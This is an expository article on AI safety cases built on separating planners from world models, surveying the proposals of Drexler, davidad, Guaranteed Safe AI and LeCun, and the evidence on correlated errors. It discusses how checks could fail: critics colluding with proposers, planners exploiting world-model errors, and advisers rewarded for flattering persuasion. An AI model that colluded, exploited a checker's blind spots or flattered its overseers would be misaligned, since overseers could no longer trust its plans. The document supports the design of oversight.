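# Safety cases that depend on keeping an AI system's planner separate from its world model

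## What does it mean to separate a planner from a world model?

A world model is the part of an AI system that predicts what will happen after a given action in a given situation. A planner is the part that uses those predictions to choose actions, or whole plans, that meet an objective. Several proposals for safe advanced AI put the two in separate components and base part of their safety argument on that separation.

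The psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested in 1943 that organisms carry "working models" of the world and try actions out on them before moving. In 1990 the computer scientist Richard Sutton turned this idea into a learning program, Dyna, that built a model from experience and planned with it. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) traces this history and finds no consensus on what "world model" means today. Some researchers apply the term to video generators, and an influential classification by Fei-Fei Li counts planners as a kind of world model. In reinforcement learning, where systems learn from rewards, the term commonly has a narrower meaning, in which the model only makes predictions and another part of the system chooses actions.

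### Predicting and choosing

Four terms carry most of the weight. A *state* is a description of the situation, with everything in it that bears on what happens next. An *action* is something the system can do. An *objective* ranks outcomes, usually by giving each one a number. And a learned world model is, in its simplest form, a probability:

P(s′ | s, a)

A learned world model estimates P(s′ | s, a), the probability that the next state will be s′ if the system takes action a in state s. "Learned" means that a neural network fits these probabilities to recorded experience, instead of an engineer writing them by hand. Real systems rarely see the full state, so they have to work from a compressed version of what they do see, such as camera images. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained a network to estimate P(z′ | a, z, h), where z is a compressed video frame, z′ is the next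 one and h is the network's memory of earlier frames.

The planner takes such probabilities and scores each action by the average value of its outcomes, weighted by how likely they are:

score(a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × value(s′)

The planner sends the world model queries about what would happen if the system took a given action, and the world model returns answers. The planner then picks the action with the best score. The *interface* is whatever passes between the two, whether states, probabilities, text or learned vectors. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the world model as descriptive and the planner as normative.

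### A delivery robot

Suppose a hospital robot has to carry a parcel from the pharmacy to a ward, and two corridors lead there. The fast corridor takes 2 minutes if clear. If a bed blocks it, the robot has to back out and go round, and the trip takes 12 minutes. The slow corridor takes 5 minutes if clear and 15 if blocked. The world model gives the fast corridor a 0.80 probability of being clear and the slow corridor 0.98.

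| Objective | Fast corridor | Slow corridor | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest average trip | 0.80 × 2 + 0.20 × 12 = 4.0 minutes | 0.98 × 5 + 0.02 × 15 = 5.2 minutes | Fast |
| Best chance of arriving within 10 minutes | 0.80 | 0.98 | Slow |

For an ordinary parcel the hospital wants the shortest average trip, and the planner picks the fast corridor. For a blood sample that spoils after ten minutes it wants the best chance of arriving in time, and the planner picks the slow one. The choice changes and the probabilities do not, which is how it should be. A bed stands in the corridor or it doesn't, whatever the robot would prefer. If the world model gave the fast corridor 0.95 as soon as the planner had a reason to want it clear, something about the goal would have got into the prediction. (Porters might move beds aside for a parcel with a red label. In that case the label belongs in the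 state, and the model may use it. The planner's preference still may not enter.)

The planner can also choose badly if the numbers it receives are wrong. Under the first objective, the fast corridor is the better choice as long as its true probability of being clear exceeds 0.68. If the true probability is 0.50, the average trip through it takes 7 minutes, but the planner still chooses it because it is using 0.80.

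A planner with only two options can compare them both. Ten junctions in a row, each with two ways out, already make 1,024 routes, and a robot arm that moves continuously has infinitely many possible movements. When there are too many options to compare, planners search by trial and improvement. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) describes the general pattern, in which the planner holds one candidate plan or a population of them and repeatedly revises it using scores from a fixed world model.

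*V-JEPA 2* (2025), for example, presents a video model from Meta and a planner that uses it to choose a robot's actions. The planner receives a picture of the goal, such as a gripper at a certain spot on a table. It generates a batch of random action sequences, runs each through the world model, keeps those whose predicted end is closest to the goal picture, and generates the next batch around them. After several rounds, it picks a sequence. The robot carries out only the first action and looks again, and then the search starts over. *RoboJEPA* (2026) uses the same kind of search with a model trained on a much larger collection of robot demonstrations.

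A *policy* maps a situation directly to an action, without first producing a forecast. Octo, the comparison system in the Meta experiments, is a policy that learned by imitating recorded robot demonstrations. It takes in camera images and a goal picture and outputs the next movements. A delivery robot of this kind, trained on the habits of hospital porters, would turn into the fast corridor without producing the 0.80 figure for anyone to look up. The policy may still contain that knowledge, but somebody has to extract it. *General agents contain world models* (2025) gives a procedure for estimating transition probabilities from the choices of a sufficiently capable policy that accepts different goals.

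### What the split is good for

One can check a prediction against reality without any opinion about goals. If the model gives the fast corridor a 0.80 probability of being clear, the corridor should be clear on about 80 of 100 trips, give or take eight or so, and a log with 50 clear trips means the model is wrong.

Earlier robots may have entered the fast corridor only after a porter waved them in. Their log might show 95 clear trips in 100, and a model fitted to it would be accurate about those trips but badly wrong about a robot that enters without being waved in. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) distinguishes P(Y | H, A), the probability of outcome Y given the history so far, H, and an action A that happened to occur, from P(Y | H, do(A)), the probability of Y when a planner makes A occur. The two can differ, and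 a planner needs the second.

Separation also makes goals replaceable. The hospital changed the robot's objective without retraining anything, and the Meta system can be given a new task by giving it a new goal picture. Chu and colleagues add that separation helps anyone investigating a failure. When a parcel arrives late, the fault may lie in the 0.80 estimate, in an objective that penalized lateness too little, or in a search that missed a better route. These faults are hard to tell apart when the parts are combined.

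Finally, the planner produces a plan before the robot moves. A person or another program can read "Fast corridor, 0.80 clear, 4.0 minutes expected" and reject it while the robot is still at the pharmacy. They can also block a policy's output, but that output doesn't include a forecast they could object to.

Many engineers avoid separating the planner from the world model because the split can make planning worse. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, call the traditional separation "potentially problematic" because the system cannot tune its model for planning. A model trained separately may learn the colour of the corridor walls but get the beds wrong.

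People who want to rely on these advantages have to argue for them, and the standard form in safety engineering is a *safety case*, a documented argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated surroundings. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims (statements that are true or false), evidence (test results, logs, proofs) and the arguments that connect the two. For the robot, one claim might be that changing the objective cannot alter the corridor predictions. The evidence could come from running the model under a hundred objectives and comparing its predictions. The argument has to explain why the result extends to untested objectives, for instance because the model never receives the objective as input. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according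 to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include them in their safety frameworks. The paper criticizes AI safety cases for relying too heavily on tests of the finished system, whereas aircraft makers also argue from design decisions made throughout development. Separating a planner from a world model is such a decision, so it matters exactly what the designers have separated.

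### Four senses of separation

In the weakest sense, *role separation*, planning and prediction are different jobs, or different calls to a system, though one network may do both. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in which one call to a language model proposes an action and another call forecasts its consequences. By default the same model handled both calls, so a blind spot in that model could affect both the proposal and the forecast.

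*Weight separation* rules this out because planning and prediction run on networks that share no parameters, or "weights", the learned numbers that determine what a network does. Zhao and colleagues also ran this version, with Qwen3.5-27B proposing actions and either Gemini-3.7-Flash or DeepSeek-V4-Flash predicting their results. Different networks can still have similar faults, since they may have been trained on similar text.

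Parts with separate weights can still be trained together. *Training separation* means that no gradient, reward or selection based on the planner's success reaches the world model. (A gradient shows which way to adjust each parameter during training.) MuZero, a game-playing system built by Schrittwieser and colleagues, lacks it. MuZero has a dynamics function that produces an imagined next position, a prediction function that rates positions and suggests moves, and a tree search that uses both. The design looks modular, but a single training objective adjusts all the learned functions together. As *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) notes, the dynamics function learns only from how well the system predicts rewards, values and moves. Nothing requires its imagined positions to correspond to anything observable on the real board. In the designers' words,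 the agent is free to invent "the rules or dynamics that lead to most accurate planning". That is fine in a chess program, but it means the world model can't be checked simply by comparing its imagined positions with reality.

Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 runs of a car-racing game under random steering and trained a world model on them without giving it the score. They then used the score to train a controller with 867 parameters to drive. But at every step the controller takes 288 numbers directly from the world model's internals, and 256 of these come from the predictor's memory and have no assigned meaning.

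Their system lacks *interface restriction*, under which only a limited, checkable kind and amount of information can pass between the components. The delivery robot has it. If its world model may return only a probability rounded to two decimals, each answer is one of 101 possible values, which is less than seven bits, and an auditor can read every message. The Meta robot appears to have good weight separation and training separation. Its planner is a search procedure with no learned weights, and the network that forecasts the results of each action learned from about 62 hours of robot video without labels for reward, task or success. But its interface is far less restricted than the delivery robot's, because each state that the model predicts is a grid of 16 × 16 × 1,408 learned features, or 360,448 numbers.

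A system can also restrict its interface without separating its weights. Dreamer 4, an agent described in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025), plays Minecraft with one network that both predicts the game and chooses the actions. The part of the network that receives the current task has access to everything else, but no other part has access to it, so the task can influence the predictions only through the actions taken. Training was separated in only some phases. Hafner and colleagues froze the shared network during the final round of reinforcement learning, but in an earlier phase they had tuned it to predict actions and rewards as well as video.

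All of these systems can be drawn as a box marked "planner" and a box marked "world model" with arrows between them. Even the language models behind current chatbots can be drawn this way, although the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) observes that their policy and world model are the same model. The drawing doesn't show which of the four senses of separation hold. That depends on which parameters each part uses, what training signals reached them, and what can pass between the parts.

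A system can be divided into two parts without separating its planner from its world model. *Cosmos 3* (NVIDIA, 2026) presents a model for robots and vehicles with two towers, each with its own parameters. One tower reasons about text and images, and the other generates video, sound and actions. The generating tower both predicts what an action will do and chooses actions. It predicts by generating video from a given action, and it chooses an action by generating both the action and the video.

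## Which proposals rely on the separation, and for what?

Six proposals for safe advanced AI base part of their safety case on dividing up the work of predicting, choosing and acting. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early writing on nanotechnology, made two of them. David Dalrymple, a researcher who writes as davidad, made two more and co-wrote a fifth. The sixth comes from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning. None of the six safety arguments requires the planner and the world model to be separate neural networks, and in Drexler's designs one network can do both jobs.

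### Drexler's services

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposes Comprehensive AI Services, a growing collection of systems that each do a bounded job, such as translating a document or designing an aircraft part. Drexler offers this as an alternative to the picture of advanced AI as a single agent that makes its own plans, carries them out and improves itself. Developing new services is one of the services' jobs, so the system that designs the part does not need to contain the machinery for improving AI, and its developers can test a stable version before anyone relies on it.

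Drexler's main example is translation. A good translation program needs some knowledge of chemistry, history and sport, and more knowledge makes it better, but it still only takes in text in one language and returns text in another. He concludes that a system can know a great deal about the world without making plans for it, as long as its developers train it for a bounded task.

Planning services look more like the agents that worry people, since they have to model the world, search for plans and talk to humans. Drexler breaks one such service, a system for engineering design, into components. The first turns the customer's wishes into a rough concept, and the second turns the concept into a formal specification. The core system then generates candidate designs, simulates them, scores them against the objectives and constraints, and repeats the process. The resulting designs are screened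 and compared with competing designs before anyone builds them.

The simulator in that loop is a world model, and the part that formulates and scores designs is a planner. Drexler does not strictly separate them. He expects components to be "distinct, yet deeply integrated" in their algorithms and representations. When discussing translation, he predicts that the best division of expertise among modules will be "soft", because developers will choose it for efficiency.

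Drexler relies instead on controlling what information each component receives, which engineers can do even if they never understand the inside of a neural network. "A component cannot transfer information that it does not have", he writes, however the components encode their messages. If the delivery robot's corridor model never receives the hospital's objective, it cannot pass that objective on. Drexler allows that a capable component may infer some of what its designers withheld, but only within limits. For example, nobody could work out a Wikipedia article from a knowledge of physics that contained no language.

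He also relies on what developers reward. Suppose an AI adviser can offer a hospital two plans, either of which saves nothing if the managers reject it. Plan A would save 10 hours of staff time a day, and the managers would accept it with probability 0.3 if it were described plainly. Plan B would save 6 hours a day, and they would accept it with probability 0.9 because it comes with a flattering description.

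| What the developers reward | Plan A | Plan B | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours actually saved | 0.3 × 10 = 3.0 | 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 | B |
| Hours saved if the managers accept | 10 | 6 | A |

The first reward favours persuasion and therefore exaggeration. The second does not depend on the probability of acceptance, so flattery does not increase it. This works only if acceptance carries no information about the case. If managers accept bold plans mainly in quiet weeks, when almost any plan goes well, an average over accepted plans will favour advice that appeals in quiet weeks. Training would need an estimate of what happens when the hospital is made to adopt a plan, written do(A) in causal inference, and that is harder to get. Drexler also worries that developers who compete for customers may end up selecting for appealing advice anyway. He concedes that there is "no bright line" between safe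 services and unsafe agents, and that people could use the services to build the agents.

### The Open Agency Model

By 2023 a single language model could translate, write code and draft plans, and Drexler reworked his idea around such models. In the Open Agency Model, generative models produce many different plans in response to a prompt, and diverse critics help people choose among them. Agents with fixed budgets and schedules carry out the chosen plan in small steps, while other systems monitor the results so that people can revise the plan.

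Drexler compares an open agency with a single agent. An agent with a goal of its own may resist having that goal changed, but a generative model receives its goal as a prompt, and the next prompt can contain a different one. A single agent's plan may also be hidden in its internal workings. In an open agency, other components have to carry out the plan, so it must be in a form they can interpret. Drexler writes that "Plans are not Transformer activations", and people can reject a plan if its proposer explains it badly. In a later comment, he adds that people need to understand the proposals more than the processes that produced them. He thinks it unwise to rely on AI systems to explain the messages that other AI systems exchange.

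Drexler's architecture separates the roles of proposing, judging and acting, but not the planner from the world model. He stresses that it "describes roles and relationships, not the systems that fill those roles". Large, highly capable models could fill any or all of these roles. On his account, language models learn world models in training, and better world models lead to better plans, so the component that proposes a plan also contains the predictions behind it.

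A critic also has to make predictions to tell a good plan from a bad one, so an open agency contains several world models, one in each proposer and critic. Much of its safety depends on whether these models make the same errors. If each critic misses a harmful plan 10% of the time, three critics with independent errors will all miss it 0.1% of the time. Three copies of one model may share every blind spot, in which case all three will miss it 10% of the time.

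Critics are also useless if they collude with the proposers. Drexler replied to this problem in 2019 and expanded his reply in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025). He argues that collusion gets harder when there are many components, when a single defector can spoil the collusion, when the components have different histories and opposed objectives, when each decision stands alone, and when the components lack shared knowledge of their circumstances. The 2025 list adds constrained communication, under which information flows only through limited channels. This is a kind of interface restriction, but it applies to every pair of components, not to a planner and a world model in particular.

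Drexler allows one model to fill every role, but he also lists shared histories among the conditions that help collusion, and copies of one model share a history. Different prompts, further training and different information might make the copies diverse enough. How diverse they have to be is an empirical question, but Drexler's argument against collusion arising draws on elementary game theory and the example of human institutions. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a later summary of his essays, he nevertheless writes as though the matter were settled, saying that trust comes from the structure and that "no component is critical".

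### davidad's formal world model

*An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (davidad, 2022) is the proposal that comes closest to a strict division between planner and world model. It divides the work into learning a world model from scientific data, finding out what people want, planning, and acting in real time. The planner uses only what the first two parts produce.

AI services that he calls modellers write a purely descriptive formal model of the relevant part of the world. Humans review it piece by piece, much as programmers review each other's code, and a version-control system records who has approved what. To find mistakes, some modellers look for sequences of events that the model permits but people would find very surprising. Other services, called elicitors, help people express their wishes in the model's formal language.

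Reinforcement learning then searches for a policy that does well according to the model and the wishes. A verified simulator looks for ways the current policy could go wrong, and another program proposes a compromise between people who want different things. Finally, the people affected read reports on the policy and decide whether to deploy it.

The formal model contains a set of probability distributions, and a guarantee has to hold for all of them. For the delivery robot, this would mean replacing the 0.80 chance of a clear fast corridor with a range, say from 0.60 to 0.85, and the 0.98 for the slow corridor with 0.95 to 0.99. At the bottom of each range, the fast corridor takes 6.0 minutes on average and the slow one 5.5, so a cautious planner chooses the slow one, although the fast one was the better choice under the single figures. The designers hope that reality lies inside the set.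 A very wide set is more likely to contain it, but may leave no useful policy that meets the guarantee.

davidad specifies in a footnote that the formal model is the "sole source of information" for the central planner. This is a strong interface restriction, and it has a benefit beyond tidiness. A planner that also read the news or watched the cameras might pick up facts that the model gets wrong, and could then use plans that look safe in the model and do something else in reality. A planner that has only the model can still stumble on such plans, but it has no information that would help it aim for them.

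The safety claim depends on a model checker, a program that examines a policy against a formal model and proves limits on what the policy can do there. Powerful AI systems may speed up the checker by guessing where to look. They can affect how long the proof takes, but not whether it is correct. davidad argues that such a proof would rule out misaligned behaviour whatever its cause, whether the policy had learned the wrong goal or learned to deceive its trainers, because the proof concerns only what the policy does. He adds that this holds only relative to the formal specification.

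He lists four assumptions. The first is that people can build a predictive model that is accurate enough to be worth planning with and that humans fully understand. The second is that they can describe safety through features of the model's predicted histories. The third is that a checker can give high-confidence limits for capable policies soon enough to matter. The fourth is that limits on the planner's time horizon can stop it from locking in the future. If one of these fails, he expects people to notice before deployment, so that the project would end as "a flop rather than a catastrophe". That is plausible if the failure prevents the project from being finished, for instance because nobody can understand the model or the checker never returns a proof. It is less plausible if reviewers fully understand the model but it leaves out something nobody thought of.

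davidad points to MuZero as an existing system with this sort of separation. It is a good precedent for role separation, and he acknowledges that its designers did not train its world model to be interpretable. But MuZero's world model also learns from the planner's success, which a purely descriptive model must not do. A commenter on the post raised a different difficulty: anything capable of finding a suitable policy would also put "adversarial pressure" on the theorem that is supposed to constrain it.

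In March 2024 davidad marked the post as largely outdated. His new text, *Safeguarded AI*, was the thesis for a research programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), and he still counted it as an open agency architecture. Its central idea is a gatekeeper, a system that uses scientific world models and mathematical proofs to work out the consequences of another AI agent's actions and keep the agent within agreed safety limits. The agent can be powerful and untrusted because its work is used only if it comes with a proof that the gatekeeper can check. ARIA changed the programme's direction in 2025.

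### Guaranteed Safe AI

In the position paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) present the same ideas in a more general form, as a family of approaches that includes the *Safeguarded AI* thesis. They argue that developers of dangerous systems should have to supply a quantitative safety guarantee rather than rely on testing, which can miss weaknesses. ChatGPT's developers, for example, evaluated it for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release.

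"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" defines a guaranteed safe system as having three components besides the AI itself. The world model describes mathematically how the AI affects the world. The safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. The verifier provides a guarantee that the AI satisfies the specification relative to the world model, such as a proof, a limit on the probability of a violation, or something comparable. Under this definition, the world model must cover all future effects relevant to the specification, erring on the side of caution where it can.

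Engineers don't need a world model if they only want to restrict a system's outputs. They can verify that a hospital robot never commands a speed above one metre per second even if they know nothing about hospitals. But "never hit a patient" restricts an outcome, so to verify it they need a model of where patients walk and how fast the robot stops.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade world models by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked:

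| Level | World model | What it might mean for the delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data and the code | A policy that copies the habits of porters |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A network that generates video of the corridors |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, which people test by checking that it takes human-made models seriously | A program that proposes theories of how beds come to block corridors |
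| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | A theory of beds, doors and porters that hospital staff have read line by line |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of physical laws | A braking model that provably follows from mechanics |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | The limit on commanded speed, whatever is in the corridor |

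A single system can mix levels. The robot's brakes might be modelled at Level 4, but nobody can derive a porter's behaviour from the laws of physics. For people, the paper suggests listing possible behaviours without assigning probabilities. The porter may wait, walk on or step in front of the robot, and the verifier has to check the plan against each possibility.

They also list eight levels of specification, from none at all to one that encodes everything humans might want. Unlike an ordinary reward, a specification must be possible to satisfy completely. If the robot is rewarded for speed, it always has a reason to keep searching, because it might save another second. But a specification might require the chance of hitting a patient to be below one in a million, and once the robot meets that, it has nothing more to gain. This feature is meant to relieve optimization pressure.

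A guarantee about the model becomes a guarantee about the world only to the extent that the model is right. In a simple case, if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a policy that provably meets its specification in the model should meet it in reality over n steps with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If the model's chance of error at each step, ε, is one in a thousand, the probability of staying safe is at least 0.90 over a hundred steps and 0.37 over a thousand. Guaranteeing 0.99 over a thousand steps requires an error rate of about one in 100,000. These are lower bounds because a robot often stays safe even when its model is wrong. Critics doubt that anyone can build accurate enough models of complicated surroundings, and a planner that searches extensively may select the steps where the model is most likely to be wrong.

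The definition places few requirements on the planner. Dalrymple and colleagues describe their approach as "agnostic" about how developers produced the central AI, which may remain uninterpretable. It could be a single large network containing its own world model, and it need not plan with the verifier's model, but the check has to be independent. Yoshua Bengio, one of the co-authors, relies more on the predictor itself in Scientist AI, his proposal for a system that predicts without having goals.

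### LeCun's modules

LeCun published *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* in 2022, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist. He mainly wanted to explain how machines could learn and plan as efficiently as animals, but he has since also presented the design as a route to safety.

In his design, a perception module estimates the present state of the world. An actor proposes a sequence of actions, the world model predicts the states that would follow, and a cost module scores how bad those states are. The actor changes the actions to lower the score, and the cycle repeats. A short-term memory keeps track of past and predicted states, and a configurator sets up the other modules for the current task. The Meta robot works on the same principle, with far fewer parts.

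The cost module has two parts. Engineers fix the intrinsic cost in advance, and no later training may alter it. A trainable critic learns to predict future intrinsic costs, so the system can account for consequences beyond the end of its plan. LeCun now calls some of the fixed costs guardrails. He argues that such a system can act only by minimizing its costs, so a guardrail against harming people constrains every plan it makes. He contrasts this with chatbots, whose training makes bad output less likely but does not rule it out.

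The guardrail, however, applies to predicted states. If the world model predicts an empty corridor, a plan that would run into a patient incurs no cost. LeCun's claim therefore depends on accurate predictions as much as on well-chosen costs. It also requires that nothing has pushed the predictions toward states that give plans a low cost. The actor can find better plans by tracing the cost back through the world model to see which actions to change, without changing the world model's parameters. Engineers could also use the same signal to adjust those parameters, but that would end the training separation.

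LeCun's configurator further complicates the separation by adapting the world model to the current task. One adjustable model needs fewer resources than a separate model for every task, but adapting it sends information about the goal into the component whose forecasts should not depend on the goal.

### What each proposal needs

None of these authors distinguishes role, weight, training and interface separation, so one has to infer the requirements from their arguments. All six need role separation in some form. Weight separation matters much less than the usual two-box diagram suggests. Drexler lets one model fill every role, and Guaranteed Safe AI accepts any planner whose behaviour or output the verifier can check. In davidad's architecture, the world model shares no weights with the planner because it is a formal description, and people can trust it because they can read it. Two separate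 networks that nobody could read would not satisfy him. LeCun's fixed costs can't share trainable parameters with anything, or training would change them, but this doesn't require the planner and the world model to have separate weights.

Separation during training matters more. davidad's and LeCun's proposals both need a world model that the planner's success has not shaped. Guaranteed Safe AI also needs one at Levels 1 and 2, where nobody has fully audited the model's predictions, but can relax this requirement at Levels 3 and 4, where audits or proofs check the model directly.

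| Proposal | Needs | Merely prefers | What falls if a needed sense fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive AI Services | Role separation; an interface restriction on what information each component receives | Weight separation, as a source of diversity among proposers and critics | Without separate roles, the checks by independent critics; without control of information, the claim that a component cannot use or pass on what it never received |
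| Open Agency Model | Role separation; an interface that carries plans in an explicit form | Weight separation between proposers and critics; narrow channels between components | The ability of critics and people to reject a bad plan before anyone acts on it |
| Open Agency Architecture and *Safeguarded AI* | Role separation; training separation; in the 2022 version, a formal model as the planner's only source of information | Nothing further on weights, since a formal model has none to share | Without training separation, the link between the proof and the real world; without the interface restriction, the assurance that the planner cannot aim at the model's errors |
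| Guaranteed Safe AI | Role separation between the AI and whatever checks it; training separation if the world model is learned and unaudited | A world model that people can interpret; the definition leaves the planner's weights and interface open | The guarantee still holds inside the model, but no longer supports a claim about the world |
| LeCun's modular design | Role separation; training separation for the world model and the fixed costs | Weight separation between the other modules; the design passes learned representations and does not restrict them | The guardrails, because a harmful plan can receive a harmless forecast or the costs themselves can drift |

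## How would the safety case run, and which premises carry it?

None of the six proposals lists its premises one by one. For davidad's architecture, the strictest of them, a safety case would run roughly as follows:

1. *Coverage*: wherever safety is at stake, the world model's forecasts are accurate or err on the safe side.
2. *Goal independence*: the world model's errors do not depend on the planner's goals.
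3. *Sole channel*: the planner affects the world only through the plan it submits.
4. *Soundness*: a plan that passes the check meets the safety specification in the world model, up to a stated probability.
5. *Conclusion*: the probability of harm stays below a known bound.

Harm here means whatever the specification forbids. If nobody thought to forbid the delivery robot from parking in front of a fire door, the argument does not rule that out.

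The bound is a sum:

P(harm) ≤ v + m + c

Here v is the highest probability of harm that the check allows inside the model, m is the probability that the model's forecast for the submitted plan misses a danger, and c is the probability that the planner does damage by some other route. Suppose that on each trip v is 1 in a million, m is 1 in 10,000 and c is 1 in 100,000. The sum is about 1 in 9,000, and about 90% of it comes from m. Making the check a thousand times stricter would lower the sum by less than 1%.

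The goal independence and sole channel premises concern separation. The safety case would need the coverage and soundness premises even if one network did all the planning and predicting.

Goal independence matters because engineers can compare forecasts with outcomes only for plans that somebody has tried, but m concerns the plans that the planner will submit. If the model's errors tend to favour the planner's goals, an error rate measured on ordinary plans will underestimate m. A thorough search can also pick out errors unrelated to the planner's goals, which is a separate problem. Goal independence is a substitute for auditing the whole model, and would be unnecessary if coverage held for every possible plan.

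### The premises that any checked system needs

Coverage is hard to establish, partly because whether an error is safe can depend on the plan. If the robot plans to pass behind a patient, overestimating her walking speed is safe as long as the robot waits until she is well clear, but dangerous if it relies on a forecast that she will be clear sooner than she is. Underestimating her speed is dangerous if the robot plans to pass in front of her. A world model that returns a set of probability distributions, like davidad's, can allow for both slow and fast walkers.

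A good record of predictions is not conclusive either, because a correlation in past data may not show what happens when conditions change, as with the robots that porters waved into the fast corridor. *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) makes the same point about vehicles in poor visibility.

Soundness is easier to establish. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from Level 0 to Level 10 and hold that strong guarantees need at least Level 8, where testing includes a bound on how much remains uncovered. Ordinary testing falls below that level, even when automated tools search for failures. At Level 9, the verifier supplies a sound upper bound on the probability of failure. If the bound comes with a formal proof, a few hundred lines of human-written code can check the proof.

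### What a shared blind spot costs

Suppose the planner proposes an unsafe plan in 1 situation in 100, and the world model has a blind spot that would hide such a plan in 1 situation in 100. If the two are independent, an unsafe plan gets through in 1 situation in 10,000. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that redundant components have this advantage, provided their failure rates are independent.

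Now suppose that one planner error in ten falls in a blind spot of the world model, perhaps because both were trained on the same text about hospitals. In a million situations, the planner makes 10,000 unsafe proposals. The check misses all 1,000 that fall in the shared blind spot and 1 in 100 of the other 9,000, for a total of 1,090, or about 1 in 900 situations. The safety case therefore underestimates the rate of missed unsafe proposals by a factor of eleven, even though both of the original error rates were right.

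Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a general formula for two checkers with error rates p₁ and p₂ and a correlation of ρ between their errors:

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

With both rates at 0.01, the first term is 0.0001 and the second is 0.0099ρ. A correlation of 0.1 gives a total of 0.00109, as in the example. The correlation matters more when errors are rarer. If each part erred 30% of the time, a correlation of 0.1 would raise the joint failure rate only from 9% to about 11%.

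Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and it has long been a problem in physical machines too. The software researchers Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because a single mode of vibration affected all three parts of a redundant system. They also ran the best-known test of whether separate development prevents such failures in software.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

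In the 1980s some engineers hoped to get very reliable software by having separate teams write the same program and taking a vote among the versions' outputs. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether the versions would fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program to read radar data and determine whether an interceptor missile should be launched. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. After each program had passed 200 random tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million more and compared the results with those of a trusted version.

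Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if the programs failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

Some of the shared mistakes were in geometry. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which works in exact arithmetic but not on a computer that rounds. Programs from both universities failed on the same inputs, and the most experienced real-time programmer also made several of the common mistakes. Keeping the programmers apart did not make their errors independent, perhaps because the hard parts of the problem were hard for everybody. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the program they had studied. They warned that voting may be less reliable than the theory predicts, but they did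 not reject it.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents. Forty-eight programs passed the entry test, and 27 of them never failed. Two or more programs failed on 429 of a million tests, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. The most common mistake was again geometrical. Many agents computed the circle that passes through three points when they needed the smallest circle that contains them.

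Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for three programs combined by voting. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, and the worst group of three failed 419 times. Voting removed faults found in only one program, but not faults that two of the three shared.

### Do different language models make different mistakes?

When the planner and world model are built from language models, a developer can easily keep their weights separate by buying the two from different companies. The evidence suggests that this helps, but much less than multiplying their error rates would imply.

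*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming problems. Votes among three or five programs achieved less than half of the improvement they would have achieved if the programs had failed independently. When one model wrote all the versions, the share was below 30%.

Adding more models soon stops helping. In Kohli (2026), *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391, and the number of independent votes they were worth comes from

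k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where k is the number of models and φ is the average correlation. For nine models the answer is about 2.2, and no number of similar models would take it past 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, when independence would predict fewer than one. Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 human annotators, so some of these errors may be defensible readings of an ambiguous sentence.

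Average correlations can also understate how often all the models are wrong at once. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) covers 67 models and points out that no method of voting or choosing among their answers can succeed in that case. On open-ended questions in mathematics, coding and science, pairwise correlations underestimated how often it happened by a factor of 2.5 to 8.3.

World models mostly make forecasts, and fewer studies have measured correlated errors in forecasting. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.59 between different models' errors when 15 small models made rough numerical estimates, so 30 estimates contained about as much information as 1.65 independent ones. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) reports a higher correlation, 0.77, among three older models that forecast real events.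 That figure is probably inflated, because Spiro calculated errors by subtracting each event's outcome, 0 or 1, from every model's forecast. With this method, even two forecasters who picked numbers near 0.5 at random would seem to make highly correlated errors.

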